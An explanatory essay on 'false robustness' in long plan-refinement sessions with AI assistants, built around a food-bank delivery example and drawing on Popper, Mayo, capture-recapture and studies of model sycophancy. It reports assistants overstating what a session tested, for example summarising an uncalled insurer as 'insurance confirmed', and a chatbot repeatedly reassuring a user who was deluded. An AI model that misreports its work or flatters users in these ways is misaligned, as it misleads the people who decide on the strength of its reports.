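# False robustness from long planning sessions with AI assistants

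## What a refinement session is and what it is said to prove

People often use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan a budget, a course, a piece of software or a new way of running a charity. These assistants are large language models, programs that generate a reply to whatever text they receive, and they will criticise a plan as readily as they will write one. A refinement session is a conversation in which a user and an assistant draft, criticise and revise the same plan over many turns. It may take an afternoon or several weeks, and it can end with the claim that the plan has stood up to every objection.

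That claim is sometimes true, but a long conversation can also produce it with very little testing. Someone who sees only the finished plan cannot tell how much it was tested.

### How a session runs

Suppose a food bank wants to replace its walk-in queue with booked deliveries by volunteers. The coordinator asks an assistant for a plan, and the assistant writes version 1, which includes a booking form, delivery slots and a rota of drivers. The coordinator then asks what could go wrong. The assistant points out that some clients have no phone and could not book. The coordinator replies that support workers could book for them. The assistant accepts this and produces version 2 by adding a line about booking by proxy. The coordinator asks for more criticism, and the cycle repeats.

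Real sessions are messier. Users also raise objections themselves and leave the assistant to answer them. A revision may deal with two objections or only shorten a paragraph, and several exchanges may concern only the wording of a leaflet. By turn 40, the food bank's plan has reached version 19, and the coordinator and the assistant have raised 12 objections between them. The coordinator has to present the plan to the trustees and asks for a closing summary. The assistant sets out the plan and ends with "This plan has been tested against all objections," from which a reader can't tell who did the testing or how.

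A turn is one message from the user and the assistant's reply. The context is the text a model has available when it answers, including the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that each message and reply stays in the context and becomes part of the input for the next turn. At turn 40, the assistant answers with 39 earlier exchanges in its context, including every defence of the plan that it has already written. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context grows.

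A session made of ordinary text would take a long time to reach the context limit. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) with about 500 pages, and several current Claude models accept a million tokens. Nineteen versions of a three-page plan come to 57 pages. Large attachments can fill the context much sooner. When a chat nears the limit, Claude summarises the earlier messages to make room. After that, it may be working from a summary of an objection, even though the full history remains available to it.

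Forty turns is long by research standards. Common multi-turn tests run for about ten turns, and *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) simulated refinement with a fixed loop of 12. After the first turn, the model received only its previous output and a short instruction to improve it, so no user argued back and no conversation history built up. The paper's findings therefore need some care when applied to the food bank.

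### Advice to work this way

Many guides recommend planning with repeated rounds of AI criticism. These guides are evidence of what people do, but not of whether it works.

*Plan Refinement Loop*, an undated guide for programmers, tells the user to paste a whole software plan into a chat with a strong reasoning model and ask for its best revisions. A coding assistant then works these into the plan, and the user repeats the process with a new chat each time. A companion page, *Phase 2*, assigns a theme to each of five rounds, starting with architecture and ending with clarity, and tells the user to stop when the model suggests only minor wording changes. Lawyers get similar advice. *Prompt, Plan, Review, Revise*, from the Vanderbilt AI Law Lab, describes a faculty adviser who drafted a policy on AI use for a law journal and pasted the outline into a fresh chat for criticism. The chat found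 three problems, including a disclosure rule too vague to enforce, and two rounds of revision followed. The lab's *Stress-Test Any Plan with a Fresh AI Chat* supplies a prompt that tells the model to act as an external reviewer and end with a verdict of PROCEED or REVISE FIRST.

The law lab warns against asking for the critique in the conversation that produced the plan. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), by contrast, recommends "staying in the conversation". It found iteration and refinement in 85.7% of 9,830 multi-turn conversations from one week in January 2026, and users who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question the assistant's reasoning as users who did not. This is a correlation, and the sample covers many kinds of conversation besides planning. Plans are usually documents, and in conversations that produced a document or another artifact, such as a piece of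 code, users refined more but were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context.

Some of this advice uses engineering terms. Anthropic's *Stress-test your financial plan across scenarios* offers to test a personal financial plan "against a full range of possible outcomes". Flynn (2026), in *AI as your stress testing partner*, recommends asking models for critiques, treating them as "adversaries, not authorities", and checking any factual claim before acting on it. The software developer PhotoStructure offers a tool called Replan that makes Claude criticise its plan, generate alternatives and develop the best of them. According to PhotoStructure, Claude otherwise settles on the first workable plan, especially one the user has hinted at.

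The guides differ most in their final claims. *Plan Refinement Loop* calls convergence after four or five rounds "a reliable signal that the plan is solid". The law journal's policy, according to *Prompt, Plan, Review, Revise*, "addressed every concern the review surfaced". This narrower claim is better, because a review can surface very little. Suggestions may stop because the plan is sound or because the reviewer can't detect the problems that remain, and the user sees the same thing in both cases.

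### What the closing sentence asserts

False robustness is the amount by which the claimed testing of a plan exceeds the testing it received. A session that tests a plan thinly produces little or no false robustness if its summary is modest, but a lot if it ends with the food bank's closing sentence. The amount has no natural unit, but anyone with the transcript can estimate it by checking what the conversation supports for each objection.

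For the trustees to rely on the sentence, four premises have to be true: coverage, severity, standing and report.

Coverage is the share of the important objections that anyone raised at all. "All objections" can only mean the 12 that came up, and that count doesn't show how many there were to find. Perhaps staff at the walk-in queue notice when a regular client looks ill or frightened, and deliveries would end that. If nobody in the session thinks of it, no amount of work on the other 12 will help. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* is a forum post for people who wrongly believe they have made a discovery with a model's help. In reply to a commenter, its author wrote that such people have usually had feedback on the specifics but lack "analysis of the overall validity". The food bank could be in the same position after a dozen objections about slots, cars and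 forms if nobody has asked whether its clients want deliveries.

Severity requires that the session examined each objection in a way likely to expose a real fault. An objection is examined when somebody checks it in a way that could count against the plan and records the result. Suppose the worry is that chilled food will spoil in volunteers' cars. If the assistant replies that drivers can use cool bags and the coordinator moves on, the objection has been answered but not examined. If a volunteer drives the longest route on a warm day and measures the milk's temperature at the end, the check counts because the plan could fail it. The less likely the check is to miss a real fault, the more it counts.

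If an assistant approves an idea whether or not it is sound, asking it repeatedly provides no evidence that the idea is sound. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* describes Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto who came to believe, over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. Brooks had doubts and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. His case is extreme and very different from planning a delivery rota, but the same reasoning applies.

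An answer stands only if the coordinator and the assistant reached it on the merits and it holds for the final version. If the assistant withdrew an objection because the coordinator repeated "that won't be a problem", the objection was not answered on the merits. Later changes to the plan can also undermine a good answer. Suppose the session settles a worry about driver numbers in version 6 by giving each driver a three-hour window, and version 14 cuts the window to one hour because clients dislike waiting in. The answer was good for version 6, but nobody has checked it for version 19, and the objection is still counted as dealt with.

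Report requires an accurate summary of what the session did. "The coordinator will ring the insurer" can become "insurance confirmed" in a closing summary, even though nobody made the call. Reporting work that the record shows nobody did is an overclaim. This is probably the easiest of the four failures to catch, because the summary can be checked against the transcript, whereas a missing objection leaves no trace there. An honest summary is also useful after a weak session. If it records that nobody timed the longest route, the trustees know what to ask for.

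The sentence needs all four premises, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, severe examination of twelve objections does not address a thirteenth that nobody raised.

### Bad plans, hallucination, sycophancy and miscalibration

A good plan can have false robustness. Even if the food bank's deliveries run perfectly from the first week, the trustees will have had less reason for confidence than the summary suggested. A plan full of faults has no false robustness if its summary presents it as unexamined.

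Hallucination is the usual word for false output from a model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for restricting the term to confident incorrect responses, which excludes answers that admit uncertainty. The field has not settled on this usage. They audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) includes summaries that contradict their source but excludes planning errors. By that definition, an invented phone call to the insurer is a hallucination, and it also breaks the report premise.

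But false robustness can arise without a hallucination. The assistant could write, accurately, that the plan contains a response to each of the 12 objections in the conversation. The coordinator could then overstate this by telling the trustees that the plan has survived every objection there is.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits the popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who define it as responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that the word is used for a much wider range of behaviour, including open agreement with a false claim, omission, selective framing and the gradual softening of a correct assessment over several turns. They treat all of it as a pattern in a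 model's output, without assuming intent. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed widely about which behaviours qualify.

Sycophancy is an obvious possible cause of false robustness, since softening and omission would damage a refinement session, but it is not the only one. An assistant with no tendency to please may miss a fault because it has no information about the local roads. An assistant may also give way to a user for reasons other than sycophancy. Some researchers count any departure from a model's first answer under pressure as sycophancy. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) instead measures conformity as a function of the model's uncertainty, which allows for the possibility that a model drops an objection because it was unsure of it to begin with.

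Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely, about 80% happen. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) call for this match at every turn of a conversation. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trivia questions and then sent it a message urging it to change its answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 6.43 to 26.41 percentage points, mostly through overconfidence. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its own words, which a user never sees.

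They could calculate that gap because they had thousands of trivia questions with known answers. The food bank has one plan and will see only one result, so nobody can calculate how well calibrated its closing sentence is. The trustees can, however, ask for the transcript.

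## When surviving criticism is evidence that a plan is sound

If the food bank's trustees ask for the transcript, they will find 12 objections, each followed by an answer. This should reassure them only to the extent that an unworkable plan would have done worse in the same session.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper came to this idea in Vienna in 1919. In the lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), he recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained it through his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it had now presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. Adler could explain any case this way. He could attribute feelings of inferiority both to a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and to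 a man who dies trying to save the child. But Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, and the photographs from the 1919 eclipse could have shown that it does not.

Popper concluded that confirming evidence counts only if it comes from "a serious but unsuccessful attempt to falsify the theory". A later formulation, which Mayo (2006) quotes in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, adds that a severe test means looking for faults where existing knowledge suggests they might be. Someone testing a delivery scheme would therefore look at the longest route and the clients without phones, and probably not at the wording of the leaflet.

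Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, made this a requirement about probabilities. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), a claim passes a severe test if the evidence agrees with it and the test would very probably have produced evidence that agreed with it less if the claim were false. Mayo calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement. She argues that Popper could never justify saying that a test would probably have caught a false claim. Her own account justifies it with the method's error rates.

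Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, rejects the reading of Popper on which a sincere search for flaws is enough to make a test severe. Even if the coordinator honestly wants criticism and asks for it in ten different ways, the assistant may still be unable to find what is wrong with the plan.

### The base-rate objection

Severity measures how well somebody has tested a claim, not how probable the claim is. The main Bayesian objection to Mayo starts from that difference. Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief and use Bayes' theorem to revise it as evidence comes in. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier, 2025) traces the objection to the philosopher Colin Howson.

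If a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it is wrong 5% of the time for the sick and the healthy alike, most positive results will be false. Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 95 of them test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 4,995 also test positive. A randomly chosen person who tests positive therefore has only a 1.9% chance of being ill, although the test clears 95% of healthy people. Howson concluded that passing a severe test is not in itself a good reason to believe a claim.

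Mayo replies that nobody should treat this as a hypothesis test. The patient is a random draw from a population with a known rate of illness, so statisticians of every school can use that rate. Statisticians developed hypothesis tests for claims without such a rate, which Mayo thinks include most scientific hypotheses. Dethier judges this reply correct.

Mayo's blog post *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014) discusses a harder example, which she has debated with the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Isaac gets test scores that only 5% of students unready for college would reach, but he comes from a town where one student in 1,000 is ready. If Isaac's starting probability is also one in 1,000, he is still almost certainly unready despite his high scores. Low scores would have led to the same conclusion, so nothing Isaac did in the exam could have shown that he was ready.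 Mayo answers that the town's rate is not Isaac's probability, and that the useful question is how well the exam tested his own readiness. Dethier expects this to persuade people who see statistics as a toolbox, but not committed Bayesians, who regard the choice of starting probability as separate from the logic.

The food bank's plan is more like Isaac than like the patient, because nobody drew it at random from a register of delivery schemes with a known failure rate. The trustees still have to vote, and a trustee who thinks most such schemes fail can reasonably ask for more than one good review. But the assistant's closing sentence is a claim about testing, so severity is the right measure for it, however likely anyone thinks the plan is to succeed.

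### What one clean review is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how much a clean review should raise confidence in a plan. Let p be the probability, before the review, that the plan has a fatal flaw. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the critic reports such a flaw if it exists. Assume for now that the critic raises no false alarms, so a sound plan always gets a clean review.

A clean review then has two possible explanations. Either the plan is flawed and the critic missed the flaw, which has probability p(1 − d), or the plan is sound, which has probability 1 − p. The probability of a flaw after a clean review is the missed flaws' share of the total:

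P(flaw, given a clean review) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With a 50% chance of a fatal flaw and a detection rate of 0.4, this gives 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%. For example, if 100 out of 200 plans have a fatal flaw, the critic catches 40 of them. That leaves 160 plans with clean reviews, of which 60, or 37.5%, are flawed.

More reviews help a great deal if they are independent, meaning that each has a 40% chance of catching the flaw whatever the earlier ones missed. Of the 100 flawed plans, 60 pass the first review, 36 pass the second, and about 8 pass all five. A plan with five clean reviews then has about a 7% chance of being flawed. But if the coordinator asks a program the same question about the same plan five times, and it always gives the same reply, the 60 flawed plans that pass the first review will pass all five, and the chance of a flaw stays at 37.5%.

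The result also depends on the starting probability of a fatal flaw, and Howson's objection is right on this point. If nine in ten schemes of this kind have a fatal flaw, five independent clean reviews lower the probability only to 41%.

False alarms make a clean review weaker evidence that a plan is sound. If the critic also objects to 30% of sound plans, one clean review lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 46%. A critic that objects equally often to good and bad plans provides no information about which are sound, however harsh its objections. An assistant that produces five objections whenever a user asks for five is nearly as uninformative, unless somebody works out which of the five are serious.

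Selective reporting does similar damage. Suppose the coordinator runs five independent reviews and tells the trustees only about one that found nothing. If the plan has a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one of the five misses it is 99%, so the trustees' estimate that the plan is sound should hardly move from 50%. Mayo illustrates the same problem with an imaginary investment firm that makes up several portfolios at random and sends customers only the one that did best.

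### Reviews that share a blind spot

Real critics are usually better at catching some kinds of flaws than others. An assistant may be good at spotting contradictions between two paragraphs of a plan but have no way to know that the bridge on the northern route closes at four. Suppose the critic can never detect half of the possible fatal flaws and catches the other half 80% of the time. Its average detection rate is still 0.4, and one clean review still lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to 37.5%. But if the coordinator asks again, a second clean review lowers the probability less than it would if the critic had a 40% chance of catching each flaw.

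| Clean reviews | Independent | Half of flaws undetectable | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 26.5% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 33.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 7.2% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 33.3% | 37.5% |

The 200 plans show why. The critic can detect the flaw in only 50 of the 100 flawed plans. The first review removes 40 of those 50 and leaves 10, the second leaves 2, and later reviews soon remove the rest. The other 50 flawed plans pass every review, as do the 100 sound ones. However many reviews the coordinator runs, the share of surviving plans that are flawed never falls below one third (50 of 150).

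Mayo could object to this calculation's starting 50%, but the problem does not depend on it. If a plan had a fatal flaw, five independent reviews would catch it 92% of the time, so a plan that passes them has passed a fairly severe test. Reviews with the shared blind spot would catch the flaw 50% of the time, whether there were five or five hundred of them.

A different critic can find flaws that the assistant would miss no matter how many times it reviewed the plan. Suppose a volunteer who has worked at the walk-in queue for years would notice 40% of the flaws that the assistant can never detect. If the volunteer reads the plan after the assistant has run out of objections and finds nothing wrong, the probability that the plan has a flaw falls from 33% to 23%.

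Mayo gives an everyday example of checks that together provide good evidence. She weighs herself before and after a trip to Britain on two scales at home and one at the doctor's office, and all three show a gain of four to five pounds. The scales work differently, and each also registers an extra three pounds when she holds three one-pound books. Each scale could be wrong, but it would be very odd if all three were accurate for books and misleading for her. A coordinator could similarly check the assistant by planting a known fault in the plan and seeing whether the assistant reports it, though a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one.

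Agreement between checks is much weaker evidence when the checks share a source of error. Mayo's example is hormone replacement therapy, which many doctors believed protected women from heart disease. Observational studies repeatedly found this benefit. But the women who took hormones were already healthier, better educated and less often obese than those who didn't, and another observational study was unlikely to expose that bias. A large randomised trial eventually found an increased risk of heart disease. To the extent that a model misses the same things each time, five reviews from it are more like the observational studies than like the three scales.

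The figure of 0.4 also depends on an assumption about which flaws are likely. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) raises this as a general difficulty for Mayo. Severity depends on how a test would go if the claim were false, but a claim can be false in many ways, and there is no general method of combining them into one probability without weighting each one, as a Bayesian does. If three quarters of the likely fatal flaws were undetectable, the same critic's average detection rate would be 0.2.

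In practice, it helps to ask about one flaw at a time. "The plan has no fatal flaw" covers spoiled food, uninsured drivers and clients who would rather queue, and no single check has a meaningful detection rate for all of them. "Milk stays below eight degrees on the longest route" can be false in fewer ways, and a thermometer will usually show if it is. Mayo recommends that scientists in general break a large question into local ones and probe each severely.

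### Repairing a plan and testing it

The discussion so far has assumed that the plan stays the same while critics examine it and find nothing wrong. In a refinement session, the critic usually finds something and the plan changes. If all 12 objections to the food bank's plan were sound and led to revisions, the plan failed review 12 times and was repaired each time. The revisions may have improved it a lot, but version 19 is a new plan that hasn't yet gone through a review without a problem being found.

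Version 2 was bound to answer the objection about clients without phones, because the coordinator asked for the line about booking by proxy to address it. Whether the answer works depends on facts that never came up in the session, such as whether these clients all have support workers and whether those workers have the time. The line may also create a new problem, for instance if a support worker books a slot and forgets to tell the client.

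Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar question, whether data used to build a theory can also support it. John Worrall held that data support a theory only if nobody used them to construct it. Mayo thinks this goes too far. Someone who counts the people in a room and announces the total has used the same data to form the claim and to justify it, yet the claim is secure. Support depends on whether the procedure could easily have produced a wrong answer.

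The same distinction applies to revisions. Adding a missing phone number to a leaflet settles the objection that it lacked one, and anyone can check by looking. But if the objection is that volunteers will drop out in winter, adding a paragraph about thanking them doesn't settle it. Plans contain both kinds of repair, and a summary that lists "12 objections resolved" doesn't distinguish between them.

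Some revisions remove an objection by making the plan harder to criticise. Popper noticed that astrologers protect their predictions by keeping them vague, and that admirers of a refuted theory can always rescue it by reinterpreting it, though this damages its scientific standing. Suppose a plan is to deliver every bag by noon, and someone objects that the vans can't do it. If the planner changes "by noon" to "as promptly as possible", the objection no longer applies, even though the vans are no faster.

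Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, make the useful criticism that Mayo's account neglects how specific a claim is. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One theory predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. Both may be right, but the second's success would be far more impressive because so few possible months would fit it. Likewise, a clean review is stronger evidence for a plan with dates, numbers and named people than for one without them.

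Comparing versions of a plan is another weak substitute for testing it. Van Dongen and colleagues use the example of a white swan to argue that the severity of a test depends on the alternatives. One white swan rules out the claim that all swans are black, so it strongly favours the claim that 90% of swans are white over the claim that none are. Mayo replies that the swan does almost nothing to show that the figure is 90%, because the comparison leaves out every other percentage. Similarly, the coordinator may be right that version 19 is much better than version 1, but version 1 had no provision for people without phones, so improving on it is weak evidence that version 19 is sound.

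### Overfitting to a critic

Statisticians know that a test can become less reliable when someone keeps using it to improve the same thing. To find out whether a predictive model works, an analyst holds back some data as a test set and checks the model against it at the end. If the analyst keeps adjusting the model and checking it again, the test set gradually shapes the model. The model can then fit the accidents of that test set, which is called overfitting, and its score rises without a matching improvement on new cases.

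Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, discuss competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants submit a model, see its score on a fixed test set and submit a better one. At the end, the organisers score each entrant's best models on previously unused data. According to Dwork and colleagues, comparing the two scores often reveals substantial overfitting.

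They also give an example with 100 records, each containing 100 measurements that are pure noise and average zero in the wider population. In the sample, each measurement will average slightly above or below zero by luck. The analyst asks which way each one leans, then builds a combined score by adding those that lean up and subtracting those that lean down. With n records and d measurements, the score's expected average in the sample is √(2/π) × √(d/n), or about 0.8 here, although its true average is zero. A score chosen before anyone saw the data would typically have missed zero by only about 0.1. Every answer the analyst received about the sample was accurate, but using those answers to decide what to measure next produced the false result.

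The textbook remedy is to collect fresh data for every new question, but this is expensive. Dwork and colleagues proved that an analyst can reuse one data set far more often if each answer includes a little random noise, which limits how much the analyst learns about the particular sample. They also describe a method in which how much an analyst can reuse the data depends on how often overfitting actually happens. An analyst who sees exact answers and adapts to them has no such guarantee against overfitting.

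A refinement session works similarly. Suppose the assistant keeps raising data protection, and the coordinator adds a paragraph, then a page, then a consent form, until the assistant stops mentioning it. The plan has now been fitted to this critic, so the assistant's silence is weak evidence of what an insurer or a client would object to.

The theorems don't apply to an assistant's objections, though, because they assume that the test data are a random sample from the population the analyst cares about. The objections are not a random sample of the things that could go wrong with a food bank, and nobody can say what population they come from. For the same reason, a new chat with the same model is not fresh data in the statistical sense. It may produce objections that the old chat did not, but it can't be relied on to reveal problems the model always misses.

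Verbal criticism also has an advantage over a leaderboard score, because an objection comes with a reason. An analyst can raise a score by fitting noise, as in the noise example, where there were no real problems to solve. But if the assistant points out that two drivers can't cover three routes at the same hour, the coordinator who adds a driver has solved a real problem. Overfitting to a verbal critic is therefore a risk mainly where changes to the plan satisfy the critic without changing anything for the clients. The section on self-refinement covers the related case of a model scoring its own work.

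### The case for long sessions

The best defence of a long session is that it can produce a good plan even when it gives very little evidence that the plan is sound. Mayo insists that a claim can be both probable and badly tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they tested the idea well in about 2012. The food bank needs a scheme that feeds people, and a coordinator with a week to write one may care more about removing faults than about measuring how many are left.

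The blind critic from the table can still be quite useful for improving a plan. Suppose that version 1 has ten serious faults, five of which the assistant can never detect, and that in every round it has an 80% chance of catching each of the others. If every repair works and causes no new trouble, three rounds in an afternoon will almost certainly remove the five detectable faults. The clients are then better off than with version 1, even though the other five faults remain.

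This defence depends on the repairs being good, and a session gives only indirect evidence of that. A track record would be better evidence, though few small charities will have one. If a charity had planned 40 schemes this way and 35 had run well, its trustees would have a reason to trust the 41st before anyone reviewed it. The record would have to include the schemes that failed or never started, and it would be evidence about the planning method more than about the particular plan.

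How much testing a plan needs also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the coordinator can begin with ten clients, keep the walk-in queue open and stop after a fortnight, a decent plan with unknown faults is good enough to start with. The trial would also test things the session could not, including whether clients want the deliveries. But if the food bank has to give up the lease on its hall before the first van goes out, the trustees have good reason to insist on severe tests of version 19 itself.

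## Whether all the objections were raised

The food bank's session produced 12 objections. The trustees can't work out what share that is of all the objections that could have been raised, because nobody knows the total.

It is hard to tell whether all the objections were raised, partly because objections are hard to count. "Volunteers might not turn up" is one objection, or four if snow, school holidays, fuel prices and boredom each need a different answer. The coordinator can change the count by splitting and merging objections without learning anything about the plan. Trivial objections, such as that a wasp could sting a driver, are also endless. It makes more sense to count only objections that would change the plan or the trustees' vote, but people disagree about which those are, and nobody can list the ones they haven't thought of.

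Peer review gives some idea of how many objections there can be. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, examined reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Only 25.8% of one expert's criticisms also appeared in another expert's review of the same paper, so an author who had answered everything in one review would have found most of the criticisms in the next one new.

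### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford built an argument about science on a similar worry in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. It concerns eliminative inference, which Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, defines as drawing a conclusion by excluding all of its competitors. A doctor who rules out every other cause of a rash and settles on an allergy is reasoning this way. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

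1. Eliminative inference is reliable only if the people using it have considered all the likely alternatives.
2. In fundamental science they have repeatedly failed to. As Votsis puts the point in a review of the book, scientists did not think of alternatives that the evidence of the day supported about as well as the accepted theory, and later scientists thought of them and adopted them.
3. Today's scientists are probably in the same position.
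4. So today's fundamental theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of, and defeating the known rivals is not a good reason to believe them.

Physicists in 1850 could not weigh Newton's theory of gravity against general relativity, because nobody had conceived of it yet. The physicist Pierre Duhem asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Stanford later supported this doubt with the historical record and offered an explanation for that record. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes him as saying that human faculties are "not well-suited to exhausting" the possible hypotheses.

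Samuel Ruhmkorff disputes the third premise, the step from past scientists to today's. His *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) argues that history provides no evidence of unconceived alternatives in any particular domain of science. He thinks the real challenge for people who believe current theories is to show that such alternatives are unlikely. Other critics accept much of the history but say it threatens only belief in whole theories, and that scientists can still trust the parts that survive when one theory replaces another.

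The same reliability condition applies to plans. A coordinator who argues that the plan is sound because every objection has an answer is reasoning by elimination, and that reasoning fails if a likely objection is missing from the list.

The historical premise is harder to transfer. Stanford could draw on centuries of discarded theories, but the coordinator has no comparable record of delivery schemes and why they failed, so nobody can say how often such schemes fail for a reason their planners never considered. Ruhmkorff's reply therefore helps the plan, since its critics can't use history to show that a hidden fault is likely. But the closing sentence still needs support, because anyone who writes "all objections" has to show that serious unraised ones are unlikely.

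Stanford's explanation changes the most. He attributes missed alternatives to the limits of human minds, but the food bank's missing objection is not hard to imagine. The staff at the queue know that they notice when a regular client looks ill. The objection is unconceived only in the conversation between the coordinator and the assistant. Two participants will miss more than a whole profession would, but the coordinator can ask somebody else, which is much easier than waiting for an Einstein.

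### Estimating what a review missed

Biologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population they can't count directly. For example, they catch some fish, tag them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry tags, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers began using this method in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection.

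Suppose two reviewers read the food bank's plan separately. Ann finds 12 faults, Ben finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. Ben found two thirds of Ann's faults, so his 10 are probably about two thirds of the total:

estimated total = (Ann's faults × Ben's faults) / faults on both lists = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they found 14 different faults (12 + 10 − 8), which suggests that one is left.

The formula assumes that Ben is no more likely to find the faults Ann found than the ones she missed. Suppose the plan really has 30 faults. Independent reviewers with lists of 12 and 10 would share about 4 of them, and the formula would correctly give 30. If Ann and Ben think alike and share 8, the formula gives 15. They have found 14 faults between them, so the estimate implies that one remains when there are actually 16.

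Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that real inspections do not fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so its estimates come out too low. They improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. A model in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) does not assume independence.

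AI reviewers would make the problem worse. Pairing every fault on Ann's list with every fault on Ben's gives 120 pairs, of which 8 match, and 120 / 8 is the same estimate of 15. Kim and colleagues report that about 3% of such pairs matched between two human reviewers and 21% between two AI reviewers. From these figures, the formula estimates a total of around 30 criticisms per paper for the humans and about 5 for the AI reviewers. The comparison is rough, partly because the researchers limited each AI review to five points, and reviewers who list only their main worries will overlap more. But the human reviews of these papers averaged nearly nine points each, so a total of five is too low.

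Seeding tests a reviewer by planting a known number of faults. The coordinator adds five to a copy of the plan, such as a driver assigned two routes at the same hour, and asks the assistant to review it. Suppose the assistant reports two of the five, along with six real faults. The obvious estimate of its detection rate is 40%, which would mean that the plan had 15 real faults (6 / 0.4) and that nine remain unreported.

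Five planted faults are too few to support that. A reviewer who detects 5% of faults would catch two or more of the five about once in 40 tries, and one who detects 85% would catch two or fewer about as often. The usual 95% confidence interval covers the rates between those two, so the six real faults could be nearly all of a total of 7 or a small part of a total above 110. Even if the assistant caught all five planted faults, its detection rate could be as low as 48%. Catching 20 out of 50 would narrow the interval to between 26% and 55%, but few people will plant that many faults in a three-page plan.

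The coordinator can also plant only the kinds of fault they have already thought of. Seeding might show that the assistant overlooks double-booked drivers, but it cannot reveal a kind of problem that nobody in the session suspects.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates, without needing a total, how likely the next use of a system is to bring a failure unlike any seen before. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of trials. If three kinds of failure occur once each in 50 trial deliveries, the estimated chance that the next delivery brings a new kind is about 6%. The paper adds an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the tester checks it and whenever the tester stops.

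In its basic form, their method needs trials drawn at random from the conditions of real use. A pilot with ordinary clients comes close to that, but an assistant's list of objections does not. If the assistant runs out of suggestions after four or five rounds, the coordinator can conclude at most that the assistant is unlikely to produce a new objection.

### How widely language models search

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how models look for evidence against their own ideas, using an adapted version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The model sees three whole numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as −9, 55 and −71. The rule could be that all three are odd, that the middle one is the largest, that they include both signs, or that one is a multiple of three. The model guesses the rule, proposes three new numbers, learns whether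 they fit, and guesses again, for up to 45 rounds.

If the model guesses "all odd", then 3, 5 and 7 is a set its guess allows, while 2, 5 and 7 is a set its guess forbids, so a yes to the second would refute the guess. The researchers compared how often each model tried the two kinds of set. Their measure is imperfect, because a set that the guess allows can also refute it if the true rule is narrower, but they kept it because most of their hidden rules are broad.

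The study tested 11 models on 80 puzzles, counting a model twice if it ran both with and without written reasoning before its answers. All 11 favoured sets of numbers that their guess at the rule allowed over sets that it forbade. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about two forbidden sets for every three allowed ones and found the rule in 73% of puzzles. GPT-4o tried one forbidden set for every four allowed ones and found the rule in 11%. Models that tried more forbidden sets generally did better, but other things mattered too. Qwen3-32B solved 41% of the puzzles with written reasoning and 33% without it, although it tried relatively fewer forbidden sets with written reasoning.

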